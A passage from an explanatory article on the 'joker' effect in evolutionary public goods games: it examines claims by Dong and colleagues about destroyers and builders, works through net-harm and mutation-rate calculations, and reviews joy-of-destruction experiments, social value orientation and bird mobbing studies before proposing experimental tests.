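| 0.005 | 92% | cycle |
| 0.01 | 18.8% | smaller cycle |
| 0.1 | no peak reported | steady mixture with more defectors than cooperators |

At a mutation rate of 0.01, the balance point has about 9% cooperators, 69% defectors and 22% non-participants. It is still unstable, so a small cycle remains. Cooperators peak at about twice their share at the balance point, well short of a majority. One can therefore infer little about the level of cooperation from the fact that all four types cycle.

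Dong and colleagues also state that cooperation requires r to be at least 2. They compared only r = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5, so their results don't establish a threshold at 2. When r is between 1 and 2, the joker condition still permits a cycle if net harm is small and mutation is rare. With r = 1.5, for example, H must be below 0.125. A mutation rate of 0.005 may be too high for such a weak cycle to persist.

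### Do builders strengthen or weaken the joker effect?

The first version of the paper, *The dual role of constructive agents in public goods games*, stated that builders could strengthen the destroyers' ability to sustain cooperation when b is below h. Dong and colleagues later revised the abstract to say that builders do not affect this ability when b is below h. Both versions state that builders eliminate it when b is above h. The new title, *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation*, emphasises this result.

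The change went beyond emphasis, but the revised discussion still includes the claim that builders widen the range of harm over which cooperation survives. For rare mutation, equal numbers of destroyers and builders, n = 5 and r = 3.5, the net harm describes the outcome more precisely.

| Harm done by each destroyer | Destroyers without builders | Destroyers with equally many builders |
|---|---|---|
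| Below 0.625 | cycle | weaker cycle if b is below h |
| From 0.625 to 1.25 | destroyers take over | cycle if b is below h |
| Above 1.25 | destroyers take over | cycle if b is between h − 1.25 and h |

Builders who give at least as much as destroyers take prevent the cycle in every row.

The original claim is therefore right when destroyers would do too much harm without builders. With h = 3 and no builders, destroyers take over the population. Adding builders with b = 1.8 lets cooperators return, because a lone cooperator among two destroyers and two builders gets a net payoff of 0.1.

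Some of this improvement would occur even if the builders gave nothing. If each destroyer does a harm of 1 and the other half of the non-participants are harmless, the average harm is 0.5. A lone cooperator then faces less damage, and the cycle returns. An experiment that added builders would need a comparison with harmless abstainers to separate the effect of gifts from the effect of having a smaller share of destroyers.

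But when destroyers can sustain a cycle by themselves, builders weaken it. The standard joker example, with r = 3 and h = 0.4, produces a cycle at a mutation rate of 0.005. Adding builders that are as common as the jokers, with b = 0.3, reduces the net harm to 0.05, which is far too little to maintain a cycle at that mutation rate. The revised claim that builders leave the effect intact whenever b is below h is therefore too broad.

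Dong and colleagues put the limit on harm, h, at about 1 when builders are absent. The limit calculated from the payoffs is 0.625 when mutation is rare, and a mutation rate of 0.005 raises it somewhat. The caption for their comparison runs lists h = 1.65 for two runs with different outcomes, so at least one value is probably a misprint. According to the text, h was below 1 in the run with a cycle.

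If there is no mutation, the starting ratio determines whether builders help or hinder. The net harm is then

H = (h − ρb)/(1 + ρ).

With r = 3.5, h = 3 and b = 1.65, the cycle requires between 1.04 and 1.82 builders per destroyer. Below that range, the non-participants do too much harm for cooperators to return, and above it they do too little to displace defectors.

### Does the cycle disappear when mutation is extremely rare?

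Dong and colleagues report that with h = 3, b = 1.5 and r = 3.5, the cycle vanishes at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and defectors dominate almost completely. They attribute this to defection being the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

Destruction, like defection, is such an equilibrium. If all five members of a group are destroyers, each earns 0. One who switched to contributing would get 2.5 − 12 = −9.5, and one who switched to defecting would get −12, so nobody gains by switching.

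Nor should defection last forever in this model. Close to a population of defectors, the combined share s of destroyers and builders grows at approximately

ds/dt = 2μ + H·s².

The first term comes from mutation and the second from the net harm. Since both terms are positive, non-participants keep increasing. Starting from none, they take about

π/(2√(2μH)) = π/(2√(μ(h − b)))

time units to displace the defectors. For h − b = 1.5, this is about 18 time units at a mutation rate of 0.005, but about 12,800 at a rate of 10⁻⁸.

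A simulation of only a few thousand time units can therefore show almost nothing except defection, even though the defectors are slowly losing their majority. The change comes sooner if some destroyers and builders remain from the initial mixture. The number of computing steps may differ from the number of time units in the equation, depending on the step size.

The outcome after the long period of defection depends on the net harm. In this example the net harm is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.625, and mutation at 10⁻⁸ supplies far too few cooperators to overcome that harm. Destroyers and builders therefore take over and remain. The report is right that these parameters no longer produce a lasting cycle, but the final state should be half destroyers and half builders rather than defection.

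With b = 1.8, the net harm is 0.6 and the cycle should survive even when mutation is rare. Defectors would prevail for about 14,300 time units before non-participants displaced them. Cooperators could then recover within a few hundred time units, but their majority would last only about 60 before defectors returned. Rare mutation would therefore leave cooperators in the majority less than 1% of the time.

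### If both types earn something outside the game

Neither the preprint on two-player games nor either version of the public goods paper covers groups in which destroyers and builders both receive a positive outside payoff. If both earn the same payoff a, and a lone cooperator can keep the return on its investment, the equations for a single type of non-participant again apply, with H as the net harm.

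When n = 5, r = 3, a = 0.5 and h = b = 0.4, and there is no mutation, non-participants make up 41% of the population at the balance point, whatever the ratio.

| Builders per destroyer | Cooperators at the balance point | What happens after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | the population spirals outwards |
| 1 | 15% | it circles at a constant distance |
| 2 | 12% | it spirals back to the balance point |

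The population behaves as it does with jokers alone when destroyers are more common, and as it does with paid builders alone when builders are more common. When the two types are equally common, they act like harmless loners.

Equal mutation rates would move all three populations towards the middle row. The circles would shrink, and each population would end up close to the same steady mixture, with cooperators at about 15% if mutation is rare.

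## Do people or animals behave like these agents?

In the models, some individuals stay out of a joint undertaking, harm or help everyone in it alike, and gain little or nothing by doing so. Others who earn less copy them. Experiments partly support this, since a minority of people will harm strangers for no material gain. There is less evidence that people harm others indiscriminately, and the way destruction spreads among people doesn't much resemble copying whoever earns more.

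### Destroying money for nothing

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people harm others when they have no ordinary reason to. Forty students at Tilburg University played in fixed, anonymous pairs. In each round, they earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, then each chose how much of their partner's earnings to destroy, up to 80 cents. Destroying earnings cost nothing and brought no money.

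In the open version, victims could see what their partners had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed up to €1.60 of each player's earnings, so victims usually couldn't tell who was to blame. Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the hidden version, they destroyed about as much after a round of heavy losses as after a round of light ones, so retaliation doesn't explain the high rate.

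This experiment had only 20 pairs, but Abbink and Herrmann (2009) found a similar difference in a game played only once, where destroying cost money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), reports that players could pay 1 for every 5 they destroyed, and that 25.8% did so in the hidden version, compared with 10% in the open one.

Many of them acted out of fear. In the hidden version, 56.3% of those who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same to them, so about 11% of all participants paid to harm a stranger without expecting an attack. The same calculation for the open version gives between 1% and 2%.

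Nobody can harm a joker, so experiments in which only one player can destroy match the models more closely. Jeon and Mago describe four such experiments, with destruction rates of 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5%. The two lowest rates come from games about striking first. When both players could strike in those games, the rates rose to 78% and about 50%.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' income in about 29% of the decisions in which they could. The rate was lowest, at 14%, in social dilemmas where players could punish one another and then retaliate, which are also the games most like a public goods game. The percentages are shares of decisions, so we can't tell from them how many people destroy habitually, as a joker does.

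### Who is watching, and whose property it is

The first two experiments suggest that people destroy more when their victims can't identify them, but the combined data are less clear. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed about 15% less often when other participants or the experimenters could see them, but the statistical support was weak. They found no reliable effect when only the victim could see them.

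Complete anonymity doesn't seem to produce the most destruction. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia in which 29.8% destroyed money when they were anonymous to the other participants but not to the experimenter. The rate was 19.4% when they were anonymous to the experimenter too, and 15.8% when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person.

Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found in *Nastiness in Groups* that people were more willing to pay to harm others when deciding in a group than when deciding alone. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate rose from about 4% to 13%, mainly because group members felt less responsible for the result.

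Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell almost to zero when experimenters presented the money as the group's joint property. This is the most awkward finding for the joker game, because jokers damage common property. But the participants in that experiment were co-owners, so destroying money cost them as much as it cost each of the others, while a joker has no share to lose.

### Does the harm fall on everyone alike?

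People often choose their targets. Jeon and Mago describe experiments in which Americans destroyed more of their political opponents' income, and Syrian refugees destroyed more of the income of people from other districts of their camp. When experimenters assigned people to groups arbitrarily, group membership made no difference.

Targeting of this kind is compatible with the models as long as cooperators and defectors are equally common among the victims, but not if destroyers single out one of the two. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Japanese participants paid to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open against the government's request. This is closer to punishing defectors than to indiscriminate harm, and it can change the outcome even in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. If Dg and Dr are both 0.5 and half the population are destroyers, cooperators do better than defectors when a destroyer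 takes at least 0.5 more from a defector than from a cooperator. Harm aimed at cooperators would have the opposite effect, and experiments with punishment have found that too.

It is also hard to divide people into cooperators and destroyers. In Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann's study of herders in southern Namibia, 32% paid to destroy another person's money, and 16% of these destroyers had also contributed more than the median in a public goods game. Destruction was more common where pasture was poor (40%) than where it was better (23%). The researchers concluded that people destroy others' money when they cannot increase the total and are afraid of falling behind. A public goods game always offers a way to increase the total, which may be one reason for the low rate of destruction in social dilemmas.

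Even the wording of a task can affect how people behave. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) found that people were especially likely to burn money when it was equally divided, and that they burned more when they were ahead than when they were behind. Both effects reversed when the experimenters described the same task as creating money. A person may therefore act like a destroyer in one setting and a builder in another, whereas each individual in the models keeps one strategy until it copies someone else or mutates.

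### How people weigh their own payoff against another's

Psychologists test people's social value orientation by asking them to choose between different ways of dividing money. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes four types. Competitive people want to earn as much as possible while others earn as little as possible. Individualistic people care only about their own payoff, cooperative people want both sides to do well, and altruistic people will give up their own payoff for others. Most people tested are cooperative or individualistic, and the competitive and altruistic types are usually small minorities.

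Competitive people don't correspond exactly to destroyers, or altruistic people to builders, as the irrigation channel example shows. Suppose four households are working on the channel and the fifth has to decide what to do.

| Fifth household's choice | Its own payoff | Payoff of each worker | Type that would choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 2 | 2 | cooperative |
| Takes water without working | 2.4 | 1.4 | individualistic or competitive |
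| Stays out and damages a sluice | 0 | 1.9 | none |
| Stays out and repairs a sluice | 0 | 2.1 | altruistic |

A competitive household would free-ride, because that earns it more than vandalism and hurts the workers more. If the other four households were all free-riding, though, it would damage a sluice, because that would put it 0.1 ahead of them, while free-riding would earn it only as much as they get. So competitive people would turn to destruction when almost nobody contributes, which is also when jokers spread in the model. An altruistic household among free-riders would work, because that gives each of the others 0.6, while repairing a sluice gives each only 0.1.

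Saponara and colleagues also estimated how much weight people give to another person's payoff. Their 326 participants played a game in which two people take turns to either claim the larger part of a growing sum or pass. If both players always passed, they got nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. The researchers fitted the choices with an evolutionary model in which a weight of 1 means caring about the other person's payoff as much as one's own, and a negative weight means wanting the other person to lose. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 in the version that ended with nothing and 0.4 in the version that ended with an equal split.

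In Abbink and Herrmann's game, someone who cares only about the two payoffs would pay 1 to destroy 5 if the weight they put on the other person's payoff were below −0.2. They would pay 1 to give the other person 5 if it were above 0.2. A population with a weight of 0.1 would do neither, and one with a weight of 0.4 would help. But a single weight for the whole population doesn't show how many people fall below −0.2, and a few destroyers are enough to start the joker cycle.

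### Would people copy a destroyer?

Jokers spread because they escape the damage they do to others. In the joy-of-destruction game, destroyers run the same risk as everyone else of having their money destroyed, and in the costly version they also pay to destroy. If people copied those who earned more, costly destruction would therefore die out in a large population. At a price of 1 for every 5 destroyed, a lone destroyer earns more than the average of the others only in a population of fewer than six people. When destruction is free, destroyers and non-destroyers earn the same on average, so copying wouldn't favour either.

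Something other than money must therefore keep destruction going in these experiments. Jeon and Mago's formula for a player's satisfaction includes pleasure in destroying, pleasure in doing a lot of damage, retaliation, and the wish to be ahead. One could count these pleasures in a destroyer's own payoff, a, which speeds up the destroyers' spread in the model of Khatun and colleagues. But people who compare only earnings would not notice the pleasure, so it would give them no reason to copy the destroyers.

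People copy destructive behavior, but not necessarily because it is profitable. In an experiment with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, participants were more than twice as likely to follow destructive peers if the victim belonged to the Roma minority than if the victim shared their own ethnicity, a difference that the destroyers' earnings don't explain. When peers were peaceful, this discrimination almost disappeared.

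### Birds, predators and common enemies

Arenas and colleagues point to animals that cooperate more when they are in danger. Their main example comes from a study of pied flycatchers, small songbirds that mob predators by gathering around them and calling. A bird that joins its neighbours' mob takes a risk to protect their nest.

Krams, Berzins and colleagues (2010), in *The increased risk of predation enhances cooperation*, tested whether a greater sense of danger makes birds more willing to help their neighbours mob a predator. For five days, the researchers showed some pairs of flycatchers nesting in neighbouring boxes a stuffed tawny owl and played alarm calls, while others saw a stuffed mistle thrush, which is harmless. They then placed the owl near one nest in each pair of boxes and watched the neighbours. Neighbours that had already been exposed to the owl always came to help, compared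 with 61.5% of the time for those that had seen the thrush. The owl-exposed birds also came closer to the owl and mobbed it more intensely.

Other evidence is mixed. Sandoval and Wilson (2012) knew of only one other study of local predation pressure and mobbing, and it had found the opposite, with forest birds mobbing more strongly where the pressure was low. Halliwell, Biddiscombe and Hatchwell (2023), in *Experimental variation of perceived predation risk does not affect coordination*, studied a different kind of cooperation and found that perceived risk had no effect on how long-tailed tits coordinate the care of their young.

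Even if danger makes animals more cooperative, this isn't the joker effect. Jokers multiply when other players copy them, but prey such as flycatchers don't become predators. The number of predators depends on food, nest sites and their own enemies, so a predator is more like a destroyer whose share of the population is fixed. Predators also get food from their attacks, whereas jokers gain nothing from the harm they do.

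The birds adjusted their behaviour within days. The stuffed owl killed no birds, so unlike jokers, it did not shrink the group or lower anyone's payoff. Cunha, Fontenelle and Griesser (2017), in *Predation risk drives the expression of mobbing across bird species*, likewise found that birds responded differently to two model owls posing different risks. Mobbing can also drive a predator away, as wartime allies hope to defeat their common enemy, while cooperators in the joker game can only offset the damage. Nesting neighbours meet repeatedly and may return favours, which players in the joker game cannot do.

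### What would count as a test

None of these experiments lets people choose between contributing, free-riding and leaving the game to damage it, so none tests the joker cycle. Arenas and colleagues support the cycle with mathematics and simulations.

Experimenters could test for the joker effect by drawing groups of five at random from a larger pool of anonymous participants, with r = 3 and h = 0.4. After each round, everyone would see the average earnings from each of the three choices. If the joker effect occurs, destroyers should displace free-riders, then contributors should displace destroyers, and then free-riders should displace contributors, in a repeating cycle. A single burst of cooperation would not be enough to show the effect, because harmless abstainers can also produce one.

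A full cycle might take longer than an experimental session, because destroyers have almost no advantage over free-riders when they are rare. Experimenters could instead use computer players to start the pool at different mixtures of strategies and check whether each strategy's share grows or shrinks.

Experiments could also use computer players to separate the joker effect from a deliberate response to a common enemy. If computer players keep the destroyers' share at 20%, free-riders earn 0.25 more than contributors on average, so people who copy higher earners should contribute less over time. At 50%, contributors earn about 0.16 more, so contributions should rise. If contributions already rise at 20%, people are probably reacting to the threat. A further test could replace the destroyers with the same number of harmless abstainers. This leaves the earnings gap between contributors and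 free-riders unchanged, so any difference in contributions must come from the harm itself.
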